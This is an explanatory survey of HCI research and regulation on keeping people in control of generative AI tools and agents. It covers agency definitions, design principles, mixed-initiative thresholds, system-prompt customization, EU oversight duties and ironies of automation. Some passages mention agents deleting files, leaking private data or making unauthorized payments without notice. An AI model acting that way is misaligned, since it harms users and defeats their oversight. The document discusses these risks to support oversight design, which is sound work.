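# Design principles for human agency and oversight in generative AI

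## What agency, control and oversight mean in this research

Design principles for human agency and oversight in generative AI are general statements of what a product should achieve so that its users stay in charge of what it makes and does. Generative AI systems produce artifacts such as text, images or code, rather than only classifying things or predicting a number. Most of the principles come from human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computers and how to build computers that people can use well. The early sets of principles covered tools that answer a request and then wait. Since 2025, researchers have also written principles for agents, which plan several steps and carry them out with software tools, without a human instruction for each step.

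Papers on human-computer interaction (HCI) often discuss agency without defining it. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 HCI papers from 1990 to 2022 on agency and its near-synonym autonomy, and found an explicit definition in only 58. In another 55, the meaning was unclear or shifted between passages. Two papers that both report "more agency" may therefore have measured quite different things, which probably explains some of the disagreement over design.

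### Three terms that are easy to confuse

*Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025), a review of 134 papers on people making things together with AI, offers a workable distinction between agency and control. It uses *agency* to mean starting an action on purpose, together with the experience of directing the outcome toward one's own goals. *Control* refers to the commands, settings and edits through which a person carries out an intention. For example, a novelist exercises agency in deciding that a chapter should end in a quarrel, and control in using the prompt box, the "regenerate" button and the delete key to produce that ending.

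Users don't separate the feeling of agency, usually called *sense of agency*, from control itself. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) reports how a small group of people who use generative AI for creative work understood the term. Six described it as control over the process, four as control over decisions and three as ownership. The group came from the researchers' own institution, so the counts are weak evidence about users in general, but they are a reason to be careful with questionnaires that ask people how much agency they felt.

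*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines *oversight* as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Oversight overlaps with control, since an override button serves both, but it also requires the overseer to notice that something is wrong. *Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Someone who rejects everything never over-relies but doesn't rely appropriately either, so a study that counts only accepted errors can make a design look effective when it merely makes people suspicious.

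Bennett and colleagues sort the literature on agency by four aspects. The most relevant here is the distinction between material agency, which is what a person can in fact bring about, and experienced agency, which is the feeling of bringing it about. Of the 161 papers they reviewed, 113 dealt with material agency and 79 with experienced agency, but only 33 dealt with both. The two can differ. In two of the reviewed papers, researchers used electrical stimulation to move people's muscles before they could react by themselves. Delaying the pulse slightly made people feel more agency, although the machine still acted first.

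The other aspects in Bennett and colleagues are quicker to state:

- *Causality and identity.* A person can carry out an action (122 papers) or decide on it (99). Separately from either, the outcome may or may not fit the person's values and goals (41), and technology may change those values (24).
- *Time-scale.* Papers looked at interactions of a few seconds (13), at episodes of up to some hours (113), or at days and years of a person's life (77).
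- *Independence and interdependence.* Some accounts stress acting without others, some stress relying on them.

A tool can leave someone fully in control while they use it but less able to do the job a year later. A one-hour experiment would measure only the immediate effect.

Suppose the manager of a small charity asks an AI program to draft the annual report. She can set the tone, length and reading level, and request as many new drafts as she likes. None of those settings determines which project comes first in the draft, so she has plenty of control but little say over the result. She then rewrites the opening herself, likes it, and feels that the report is hers, so her sense of agency is high. If the draft also gives the wrong total for donations and she misses it, her oversight has still failed.

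Parts of this pattern have appeared in experiments. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) gave 300 people an app to support a goal such as walking more. In four of the five groups, an AI model generated the app on the spot. Some participants could revise theirs up to three times by describing the change they wanted. Compared with receiving a generated app that could not be changed, this extra control had no detectable effect on any of eleven outcomes, including sense of agency. The comparison was exploratory, and with 60 people per group it could easily have missed a small effect. Each request also made the model rewrite the whole app from a fixed plan, without the current version as input, so participants had only limited control over the result. The null result therefore doesn't show that revision tools in general have no effect.

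The reverse case is feeling in control without having it, which Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) studied in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. They had 762 US adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute, and gave some of them a "popularity" slider that only shuffled the posts. Using the slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, but participants chose whether to use it, so part of this small increase may reflect the kind of people who did. An earlier experiment had found that such a slider raised satisfaction with the feed by about one point on a seven-point scale, while Hsu and colleagues found a gain of 0.13. Fake controls therefore fool people less than the field once thought, though the effect may not be zero.

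### What generative AI changed, and what agents add

In a spreadsheet or a drawing program, the user issues every step. With generative AI, users state what they want, mostly in ordinary language, and leave open how to produce it. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) calls this "intent-based outcome specification", a phrase from the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen. The user still makes the decision that starts the work, but the model does most of the execution, including decisions about wording, brushwork or program structure that the user used to make.

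*Generative variability* is the tendency of a generative system to give different outputs, of different quality, for the same input. Someone who presses "generate" twice with the same prompt gets two different pictures. If both are poor, it is hard to tell whether the prompt or chance is responsible, so users usually resort to trial and error.

A related problem is that checking has become harder, because long passages of text or code often have no single correct answer. Mitchell and colleagues point out that overseers of older AI systems mostly had one output to judge, a prediction or a risk score. The idea of appropriate reliance assumes that output is either right or wrong, so it fits long text and code somewhat less well. The wrong donation total in the charity's report is clearly an error, but a bland paragraph about volunteers is not. Researchers need tasks with an answer key to count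 missed errors, and it is an open question how far their findings apply to work without one.

Agents also take actions that affect the world. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent may delete files without notice, send out sensitive information, make private data public or make an unauthorized payment. Unlike a bad paragraph, which a reader can discard, a payment may be impossible to recover by the time anyone reads the agent's summary of its work, so some of the checking has to happen while the system is running. Testing before release can't replace this checking, because developers build agents to choose their own steps in tasks that nobody specified in detail, and no one can list every sequence of actions in advance.

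A nuclear plant employs operators whose job is to watch the plant. With an AI agent, the person who wants the task done usually also supervises the agent, approving steps in between other work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. Its description of this supervision is hard to dispute, but its claims about how supervising affects people need separate evidence.

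### From mixed initiative to guidelines for AI

A design principle usually comes with more specific strategies. For example, Weisz and colleagues propose the principle "Design for generative variability", and one strategy for following it is to produce several outputs for one request. They chose the word "principles" over "guidelines" to show that the statements are fundamental.

This line of research goes back to a 1990s debate in human-computer interaction (HCI). One camp wanted software that senses what users are doing and acts for them, while the other wanted better ways for users to manipulate things on the screen directly. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed combining the two, so that person and program could each take the initiative, and set out twelve principles for doing so. They include considering uncertainty about the user's goals, asking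 the user to resolve uncertainties that matter, and letting the user start or stop the automation easily.

His test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it waited, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. Leaving the asking aside, the rule for acting is a piece of decision theory. Let B be what the user gains if the program acts when its help is wanted, and C what the user loses if it acts when its help is unwanted, each compared with doing nothing. Setting the expected value of acting equal to that of waiting gives the threshold probability

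p* = C / (C + B)

and the program should act only when its estimate lies above p*. If an unwanted action costs three times what a wanted one gains, the threshold is 75%. The formula still describes the choice that an agent's designer faces in deciding when the agent should stop and ask. It is only as good as the estimates that go into it, though, and the cost of an unwanted action is much easier to guess for a calendar entry than for an agent with access to a company's files.

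Twenty years later, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) gathered 168 candidate recommendations from industry, the press and research papers, and reduced them to 18 in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. Horvitz was a co-author, and eight of the 18 correspond to principles in his earlier paper. The guidelines are ordered by when they apply, from first contact ("Make clear what the system can do") to system errors ("Support efficient correction") to changes over months. In the main test, 49 design practitioners applied the guidelines to 20 products, such as music recommenders, navigation apps and autocomplete, and judged whether the guidelines were relevant and clear. The test did not measure whether users do better with products that follow them.

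Weisz and colleagues thought that this work fitted generative AI poorly. They argued that existing guidelines mostly addressed discriminative AI, which draws boundaries between classes. Google's guidebook, for example, advises designers to plan for the people who label data and to weigh false positives against false negatives. Generative tools often use pretrained models that need no new labels, and a generated image is neither a false positive nor a false negative. They conceded that the 18 guidelines adapt more readily, with exceptions. The guideline to make clear what a system can do is hard to follow when the system's abilities surprise its own developers. Making clear why a system did something may also matter less to a person who just wants a good picture.

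The case is persuasive for variability and for the loss of control over steps, but somewhat less so elsewhere. Amershi and colleagues had already complained that AI features behave inconsistently, which breaks an old rule of interface design, so variability looks more like an old problem getting worse than a new one. The point about explanations holds for pictures but not for agents, since a user whose agent has just deleted a folder will want to know why.

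### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI systems the Act classes as high-risk effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be enabled to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be enabled to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. The article does not set a share of errors that overseers have to catch.

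As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, set their start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I.

### Three views and four questions

Researchers disagree about what design should do for the people in this position. Some want to give users more control over what a system produces and how. Others want to redesign the work to account for the known side effects of automation, above all the "irony" that automating a task can make the human's remaining part harder. Still others mainly want to protect overseers' attention and skill. The choice between these views depends on four questions: whether people can find a system's mistakes by reviewing its work, whether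 slowing users down makes them check more carefully, whether regular use of AI weakens the skills that oversight needs, and how well anyone has tested the design principles.

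## The case for giving users more control

Generative AI moved many small decisions from the user to the model, and the most direct remedy is to give some of them back to the user. Researchers who take this view want products that let people steer the model before and while it works, then inspect and correct its output. They accept that users will leave some decisions to the model. Someone who knowingly lets it choose the color scheme, and can take that choice back later, is still directing the work toward her own goals. The hard part for designers is working out which decisions to offer users, and when.

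### Six principles for generative tools

For tools that answer a request and then wait, Weisz and colleagues offer a detailed version of this advice. They propose six principles, with four strategies for each:

- *Design responsibly.* Solve a real problem for users and limit harm. This includes deciding whether users should see abilities of the model that go beyond the intended use.
- *Design for mental models.* Help users understand how the tool behaves, and let the tool take account of who they are.
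- *Design for appropriate trust and reliance.* Help users tell when they should rely on the output and when they shouldn't.
- *Design for generative variability.* Help users manage the different outputs that a single request can produce.
- *Design for co-creation.* Let users influence how the model generates, and let both sides work on the result.
- *Design for imperfection.* Help users understand and work with output that falls short of what they expected.

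The co-creation principle was originally called "Design for Human Control". The team renamed it because designers who tried out the list often took "controls" to mean any tool in the product, such as Photoshop's ordinary editing tools. The old name still describes the principle's purpose fairly well.

Weisz and colleagues also distinguish two goals that users may have. In *optimization*, the user wants one artifact that meets her criteria, such as a function that works or a picture of a particular scene. In *exploration*, she generates things to learn about a field or see possibilities she hadn't thought of. The same person often switches between the two. For example, software engineers used a code translation tool both to get the translated code and to learn more about programming. Controls that help the user write the request or share the editing matter more for optimization, while controls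 that provide a spread of different outputs matter more for exploration.

Probably the best reason to expect users to still need control as models improve is that a prompt rarely contains everything its writer has in mind. Weisz and colleagues distinguish flaws in the output, such as bugs or invented facts, from mismatches between what the user wants, what she writes in the prompt and how the model interprets it. Better models can remove flaws, but mismatches would remain even with a model that never made an error. With this distinction, Weisz and colleagues anticipated part of the objection that some of their advice may look unnecessary because models have improved so much since the 2023 product examples behind these principles.

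### What the strategies add to the screen

Suppose a bicycle maker has to recall 4,200 bikes because a brake lever can crack, and its press officer uses an AI tool to draft the press release. The first version of the tool has a text box and a "generate" button. She types "press release about our brake recall" and gets a page of fluent text. Her prompt left the model to determine whether to open with the danger or the company's quick response, whom to quote, and how to describe the refund.

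*Help in specifying outcomes* adds a short form above the text box, with fields for who will read the press release, what they should do, and which facts must appear. The commercial examples from 2023 were more modest, such as the newsletter of prompt-writing tips that Google sent to users of its Bard chatbot (now Gemini). A form helps the press officer more because it prompts her to consider the important decisions before the model makes them.

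*Generic controls* work in much the same way across tools, whatever they produce. DreamStudio, an image generator, had a slider for the number of images and a field for the random seed, a number that fixes the random part of generation. With such controls, the press officer can now ask for four drafts. She will probably never touch the seed, but if she kept it fixed and changed one phrase in her prompt, differences between the drafts would come from that phrase rather than from chance.

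*Task-specific controls* depend on the field. The music generator AIVA lets users choose an ensemble and an emotion. A press-release tool might offer settings for length and reading level, and a switch that puts the safety instructions first. Only the switch affects the content, which the charity manager's settings left to the model.

*Co-editing* lets the user work on the draft in an ordinary text editor. She rewrites the first paragraph herself, then selects the second and asks the model to shorten only that one. Adobe did something similar by putting its image generator inside Photoshop, next to the other editing tools. Of all the strategies, this one gives her the most control, because she can change anything without first describing the change to a model.

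*Visible uncertainty* can be as simple as a line under the text box warning that the tool makes mistakes. That warning applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't show users which ones to check. A research prototype for translating computer code did better by highlighting pieces of code according to the model's confidence in them. In the recall draft, the tool could highlight "no injuries have been reported", a claim the press officer never supplied. However, a model can have high confidence in a false statement, so a sentence without a highlight may still be false.

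*Rationales* show where output came from. For example, clicking on a sentence might open the passage it draws on in the engineers' report. Weisz and colleagues also count the model's step-by-step reasoning as a rationale, but a source document is easier to check.

*Ways to improve outputs* include buttons for a shorter, simpler or more formal version, as Bard had. Some image generators let users erase part of a picture and regenerate only that part. The same approach works for text, such as a stilted quotation from a chief executive. A history of earlier drafts also helps, because the same prompt may never reproduce a good one.

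*Stating the AI's role* tells the user which actions the tool will and won't take without being asked. GitHub called Copilot, its programming assistant, a "pair programmer". Copilot proposed code unprompted, but nothing entered the file until the programmer accepted it with a keystroke. The press-release tool could display the line "drafts only, never sends" and mark the passages the model wrote. Weisz and colleagues warn that a human name, a face or an animated typing bubble may make users think they are dealing with a person.

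The finished screen gives the press officer a real say over the release. It also has a form, four drafts, several settings, underlined passages and links to sources, all for a one-page text that she could have written in an hour. Weisz and colleagues describe their list as a toolbox for designers to choose from, and the example suggests that they should choose only a few tools. The form and the editor give her back the decisions that matter most in a recall. The uncertainty marks and source links help her check the facts if she looks at them.

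### Which controls researchers have built

Zhang and colleagues looked at what researchers had actually built. Of the 134 papers in their review, 106 described a system in enough detail to classify the role that the AI played:

| Role of the AI | Definition | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Acts only when the user calls on it | 18 |
| Reactive | Responds directly to what the user does | 34 |
| Semi-active | Starts an action under specific conditions | 12 |
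| Proactive | Takes the initiative independently | 9 |
| Cooperative | Works alongside the user | 33 |

The boundaries between the categories are blurry. In their examples, Zhang and colleagues use "passive" for a subtle influence on how people work together and "semi-active" for support that the user requests, which closely resembles the table's definition of passive. The exact counts therefore deserve little weight. The rarity of proactive systems (9 of 106) is more informative. Because the search ended in August 2024, the review covers a literature in which the user nearly always acted first, and it provides little information about agents.

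The review also separates three questions about how a system divides decisions between people and AI: who has the main authority, whether that is fixed in advance or shifts during the work, and at what level of detail people exercise it. The last is easy to overlook. A writing assistant that suggests the next sentence may have the same buttons as one that suggests the next paragraph, but the writer makes far more of the decisions with the first.

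The catalogue of controls has twelve entries, three for each point at which a user and a system meet:

| Point of contact | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Guided input; memory of context; transparency about how the system works | An image tool takes the user's location and the weather into account |
| Action | Several channels such as speech, sketches or gestures; division of roles; directing attention | A user combines a sketch with a text prompt |
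| Output | Editing and intervening; adjustable levels of help; visible step-by-step reasoning | A cinematographer adjusts a camera robot's path while it is filming |
| Feedback | Displays of confidence; explanations; repeated rounds of feedback | A tool ranks its suggestions by the model's confidence |

About five of the twelve mechanisms in this catalogue, including confidence displays and visible reasoning, mainly give the user information rather than control. They help with oversight, but a person can't use a confidence score to carry out an intention. A product could use many of these mechanisms and still leave its user unable to change much.

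Different fields favor different combinations. In writing and programming, the AI usually cooperates with the user by exchanging text, with repeated feedback and some transparency about what the AI did. In visual art, the AI more often starts by reacting to a prompt and becomes more cooperative as the artist refines the picture, so artists control it mainly through help with prompts and rounds of revision. More complex projects that mix several kinds of input also need an explicit division of roles.

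Medicine is the most conservative of the fields. The AI mostly responds to clinicians, who keep the final decision. One system, for example, suggests urgent combinations of symptoms to nurses on emergency calls. Systems for entertainment and accessibility give the AI more initiative. One for people with motor impairments proposes what they might want to say from a few keywords. For someone who finds typing slow and tiring, an AI that takes the initiative may increase agency rather than reduce it.

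These patterns show what researchers chose to build, and how often they chose a design is not evidence that it works. The account of each field also draws on only two to four example papers. Still, the contrast between medicine and entertainment makes sense, because a bad suggestion does far more harm on an emergency call than in a music app.

### Fourteen principles for agents

An agent complicates all this because it acts between the user's instructions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, drew on 106 papers to propose 14 principles, which they arrange by when each applies:

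- *At the start*, set accurate expectations, fit the agent's human likeness to the task, and establish what kind of relationship this is (an assistant or a companion, say).
- *During the work*, negotiate shared control, make the agent's intent transparent, use suitable social cues, and manage how often the agent takes the initiative.
- *Over time*, adapt to the user's current state, store the user's goals and values as well as past actions, prevent unhealthy dependency, and keep behavior consistent.
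- *When things go wrong*, share the work of repair, fit the recovery to the type of failure, and combine an explanation with an acknowledgment of the mistake.

The principle of *shared control* is closest to this section's argument. Zhu and colleagues say that an agent's autonomy should vary with the phase of the task and the risk, and that the user and agent can negotiate it. The user must always have an explicit way to override the agent or adjust its autonomy. Suppose the press-release tool becomes an agent that also compiles a list of journalists and emails them. It might search for addresses without asking but stop before sending anything. The press officer could loosen that rule for a routine product announcement and tighten it for a recall.

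Some studies support shifting control between the human and the agent rather than keeping it fixed. In one study, You and colleagues found that the agent should lead while goals are being introduced and the human during revision. Verhagen and colleagues found that when agents had more autonomy in morally significant decisions, people trusted them less, agreed with them less and felt less in control.

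In *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to design their ideal interface for planning a trip and for moving to a new city. All 12 wanted control to shift back and forth between them and the AI. One wanted recommendations at first, when she didn't know what she was doing, and to take the lead once she had a plan.

The DuetUI system breaks a task into cards that the user can reorder, and builds the screen as the task proceeds. It also records the user's actions and treats them as guidance. For example, if the user clicks a filter for flights, the agent narrows its search to flights. In a study with 24 participants, Xu and colleagues found that DuetUI improved efficiency and usability over a baseline system.

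Steering by clicks takes little effort, but users may not know they are doing it. In the designers' example scenario, a traveler sorts apartments by price, and the system infers that he is on a tight budget and starts recommending cheap attractions. He may only have wanted to see the list in order. In a separate test on ten tasks, the system with this feedback loop switched on produced more of the items that an expert designer had listed as needed, but a larger share of its detailed items were not on the expert's list. Some of those extras may have been welcome. Users can correct a wrong inference only if they can see it, so shared control depends on the next principle.

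That principle concerns *visible intent*. The agent should show its reasoning and what it means to do next, in as much detail as suits the task and the user's expertise. For the press officer, "I will email these 40 journalists at 9:00" is more useful than a page of reasoning about media strategy. Zhu and colleagues argue that too much explanation slows people down and too little erodes their trust. They cite studies in which explanations of an agent's behavior improved human performance, especially in complex systems, and in which a structured account of a plan improved understanding. They also cite a negotiation study which found that exchanging information implicitly can improve the outcome while the user understands less of what happened. An agent that people find efficient may therefore be harder for them to oversee.

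*Proactive initiative* covers notifications, suggestions and anything else the agent starts. Zhu and colleagues recommend that agents respond by default and interrupt only when the urgency of the matter and the user's current task justify it. People tolerate non-urgent interruptions poorly. In an experiment with a music-listening assistant, a high level of proactive guidance increased users' self-awareness but made the assistant seem less useful.

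Horvitz's threshold rule explains why this default is reasonable. When a message isn't urgent, the user gains little from even a welcome interruption, so the agent should speak up only if it is almost sure that she wants to hear from it. If it notices that the recall notice gives the wrong phone number, the gain is very large, and the confidence it needs before interrupting falls close to zero.

The principle on *dependency* works differently, because users can't satisfy it by using a control. Zhu and colleagues ask designers to remove features that create dependency and aren't essential to the product, such as flattery, language that encourages reliance, unclear boundaries, and exaggerated claims about what the agent can do. They want designers to treat the user's autonomy and competence as a constraint from the start, above all in products for vulnerable people.

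Support for this principle comes mostly from argument and from people's fears. In a study of imagined companions for managing stress, people valued the emotional connection but worried about relying on it too much and withdrawing from others. The principle still adds something important to the case for control, because settings alone don't protect a user against dependency.

*Shared repair* means that agent and user divide the work of recovering from a misunderstanding. Zhu and colleagues rely mainly on one experiment, in which Foosherian and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of handling a chatbot that doesn't understand a user's phrasing: the chatbot learns the user's wording, the user learns the chatbot's, or both adapt. People liked the shared arrangement best and adapting by themselves least. The experiment measured only preferences, and the kind of failure it studied has become much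 rarer since 2022. When an agent goes wrong today, it has more likely understood the request but made a poor choice at, say, step 12 of 40. Sharing the repair would then mean that the agent helps the user find that step, undoes what can be undone and continues from there. This seems sensible, but Foosherian and colleagues didn't test it.

Many of the sources Zhu and colleagues use are studies of scripted or rule-based agents. They argue that their principles still apply because they describe the relationship between a person and an agent, whatever technology the agent runs on. This is convincing for the ability to override an agent, which people need whether it follows a script or uses a language model. It is less convincing for findings about how people react to particular errors, because agents now make different errors.

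They also answer the objection that giving users this much control makes agents less autonomous and therefore less efficient. They argue that autonomy is desirable only in some contexts, and that being able to hand over control or ask for confirmation is part of what makes an agent useful. This answer is incomplete because some controls demand more of the user than others. A stop button takes almost no attention until someone presses it, whereas a request for confirmation takes some every time. Zhu and colleagues suggest assessing shared control by whether users can inspect, interrupt, override and redirect an agent. These would be good features to require, but checking for them doesn't measure how often people use them or how much work they create.

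### Control before generation

Most of the controls described so far apply after the model has produced something. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* proposes *pre-generation belief control*, which lets users correct the model's "beliefs", or assumptions about what they want, before it generates anything. The argument starts from anchoring, the tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgments toward it. A user who sees a polished picture starts thinking about how to improve it, and may never return to what she originally had in mind. If she could correct the model's interpretation of her request first, her own idea would be the anchor.

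Four principles follow from this argument. Designers should let users intervene before generation, make the model's assumptions visible, keep several possibilities open, and let users set how much the AI decides. The Proactive Co-Creator (PaCC), a Google DeepMind prototype for images, stories and videos, puts them into practice. Take a user who asks for a picture of a cat hosting a party:

1. She chooses how freely the system may fill in details. At the low setting it keeps to what she wrote. At medium it may add a party table, and at high a disco ball.
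2. The system asks three questions about points she left open, each with three to five possible answers and a "You Decide" button that leaves the choice to the AI.
3. It draws a diagram of the scene. Things she mentioned have solid borders and things the model inferred have dashed ones. She can edit or delete any of them, along with their attributes, such as the breed of the cat, and the relationships between them.
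4. Separate settings cover the scene as a whole, including lighting, style and camera angle.
5. The system combines her answers and edits into a revised prompt, which she can compare with the original before it generates anything.

In the recall example, the diagram might show "no injuries" with a dashed border before the tool writes any text. That is a better time to notice the assumption than after it is part of a polished paragraph.

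Eight people tried PaCC for 30 minutes and rated it on a five-point scale, where 3 meant their usual feeling was preserved. The average was 4.1 for sense of agency and 3.9 for control, but only 3.2 for ownership and 2.8 for authorship (the willingness to take public credit). Ownership ratings in particular varied widely. All eight thought the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their current AI tools. They disagreed about the diagram, and one designer said its structure didn't match how she was thinking. The group was small and in-house, so the ratings do little more than support running a proper study.

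The study also didn't test the central claim about anchoring, which would need a comparison group that starts from a finished picture. A list of suggested answers can anchor users too. One participant, who had chosen among the system's options at every step, said that by the end she no longer knew whether the result was what she had originally wanted.

A deeper difficulty is that people often find out what they want by looking at a first attempt. All 12 participants in Xu and colleagues' design sessions asked for something basic, looked at it and then changed their goals. A long round of questions in advance would have come too early for them. The distinction between optimization and exploration probably resolves part of this difficulty. The press officer knows which facts must appear and gains from specifying them early, while an illustrator looking for an idea may gain more from a quick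 picture to disagree with. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* includes a similar hypothesis, that controls before generation strengthen ownership more when the user already has a goal.

### Control over the instructions behind the tool

Users can edit their own prompts, but the model also receives instructions that they usually can't see. Developers write these instructions in a *system prompt*, which applies throughout a conversation and takes precedence over what the user types. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) analyzed 1,309 system prompts in *Who Controls the Conversation?* and sorted their contents into seven topics, including the AI's role, communication style, values and safety rules. They then surveyed 109 users.

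Some 79% of the participants wanted some influence over system prompts, and 89% wanted at least some transparency about them. No particular kind of control had majority support. The most popular option was setting preferences without writing the prompt from scratch (20%), followed by choosing between presets (15%) and automatic adaptation (14%). Only 8%, or nine people, wanted unrestricted editing. Several participants explained that they didn't trust themselves to edit the whole prompt, or worried that other people would remove its safeguards.

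Among respondents who wanted influence, 47% wanted it on a settings page, 38% at first use, and only 22% when the system's behavior prompted them to step in. These are stated preferences from an English-speaking sample, and what people say they would adjust is a poor guide to what they actually adjust. Neumann and colleagues cite research showing that most users never change the default settings. If so, the developer's defaults will affect more conversations than any settings page.

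Many products already let users pick a personality or enter standing instructions. Weisz and colleagues cite ChatGPT's form for custom instructions as a good way to teach a system about its user. Neumann and colleagues are more skeptical and call this "superficial agency". Such settings usually add text to the developer's prompt without changing the prompt itself, so users may believe they have more influence than they do. For example, the company behind the press-release tool might have told the model to keep every text upbeat. If the press officer then chooses "sober" from the tone menu, her recall notice could still come out cheerful. She will probably blame her own wording or the model, because she can't see that the company gave it a conflicting instruction.

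Developers can also change these instructions quickly. In one week in July 2025, xAI added and removed instructions about political neutrality and which views its Grok chatbot could express. Users who had learned how Grok behaved had to relearn it.

Access to the full system prompt would help, but only to a degree, because models don't always follow it. More control is also not always better. Drawing on earlier research, Neumann and colleagues argue that too many options can overwhelm people, and that a company may use customization to shift responsibility onto its customers. If the press officer can edit the safety rules and the release then does harm, the vendor can blame the press officer. Neumann and colleagues therefore recommend limited options that match a user's experience, with direct editing for those who ask for it and accept a warning. This compromise is reasonable if the limited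 options change something that matters.

### Where the principles pull apart

The two sets of principles conflict over how much a system's behavior should vary. Zhu and colleagues rank consistent behavior above accuracy because users can learn to compensate for errors that always take the same form, but not for random ones. Their main source is an experiment by Daronnat and colleagues (2020), in which people worked with an agent in real time and predictability mattered more than accuracy. Weisz and colleagues, by contrast, treat variation as useful. They suggest generating several outputs, highlighting the differences, and guiding the user toward possibilities she hasn't seen.

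Both views can be right, because variety helps when a person chooses among the results but does harm when the results take effect without her. The press officer can read four different headlines for the recall notice in a minute and pick one before anything happens. An agent that sent the notice to a different set of journalists each time would be intolerable, even if every list were defensible. Weisz and colleagues also advise designers to teach users that outputs will vary, so that users can expect the variation.

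Useful variety isn't always easy to separate from the unhelpful kind, however. A coding agent may structure its program differently each time it solves the same problem. Its user reviews the program before accepting it, but she also has to learn where the agent tends to go wrong, which is much harder if the mistakes appear in a different place every time. Designers can't simply remove one kind of variety and keep the other, because the same model produces both. They can restrict the agent's freedom at the steps that take effect, for example with a fixed procedure for deleting files or sending messages. Zhu and colleagues note that, over repeated interactions, people found agents with stricter protocols more useful but less likable.

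## Ironies of automation and the case for redesigning the work

Adding controls makes sense if the user's job stays roughly the same and she only lacks the means to do it well. Other researchers think that automation changes the job. When a machine starts making something, the person who used to make it has to inspect it instead, which is a different kind of work that people often do badly. On this view, another slider or a better stop button does little for the press officer, and designers should instead reconsider which parts of the work the machine does, which parts the person does, and when one hands over to the other.

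The idea comes from human factors, a field that studies how people work with machines, especially in aircraft, power plants and hospitals.

### Bainbridge's control room

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, where a computer controls a continuous industrial process. The human operator sits in a control room and takes over when something abnormal happens. Her paper is five pages long and argues from other people's studies, along with some examples from aviation. By an irony she meant a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. Her argument goes roughly like this:

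1. Designers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable. But designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of operating problems.
2. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them.
3. One of those tasks is watching. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
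4. Even an attentive operator can't fully check the computer, which decides faster and takes more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated those decisions because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should be good enough to approve them.
5. Another task is taking over in an emergency. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no time for that, and may be out of practice. Yet something has already gone wrong, so the situation demands more skill than usual.
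6. The most successful automatic systems, where operators rarely need to step in, may therefore require the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual.

Her solutions change the machine as well as the operator's job. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Operators could also run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it without waiting for anyone to take over.

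Some of these points apply to generative AI better than others. The half-hour limit applies to watching displays on which almost nothing happens, so it fits supervising an agent that works alone for hours somewhat better than reading a chatbot's answers. Time pressure also differs, because a programmer reviewing code can, at least in principle, take hours, and Bainbridge remarked that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. The difficulty of checking a machine that outperforms its user probably transfers best, and it grows as models improve, because users increasingly ask for work they couldn't have done themselves.

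Some of her evidence favored automation. In one pair of results she cites, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

### Four problems with generative AI

In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) argue that users of generative AI face the same difficulties that pilots and plant operators faced decades earlier. They reviewed recent user studies, mostly of programmers, matched them with older findings from human factors, and identified four reasons why people lose productivity with these tools.

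Generative AI shifts people's work from producing to evaluating. A programmer who receives a function from a model has to work out why each line is there, which they would already know if they had written it. Simkute and colleagues explain this problem in terms of *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. People develop less of this awareness when they only watch a process than when they carry it out. In one older study, air traffic controllers were better at spotting aircraft on conflicting courses without an unreliable automated aid than with it.

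*Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) is the closest match in generative AI. It compared Copilot with traditional autocomplete in an experiment with 24 participants. People using Copilot failed to complete their tasks more often, and those who succeeded were no faster. Participants had trouble understanding and debugging code they hadn't written. Most still preferred Copilot for daily work because it gave them a starting point and saved them from searching online.

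The amount of output makes evaluation harder. When stock traders went from making trades to monitoring automated ones, they couldn't keep up in real time, so they began to watch at a more general level and missed more trades. Programmers do something similar when they scan many code suggestions for familiar keywords instead of reading them.

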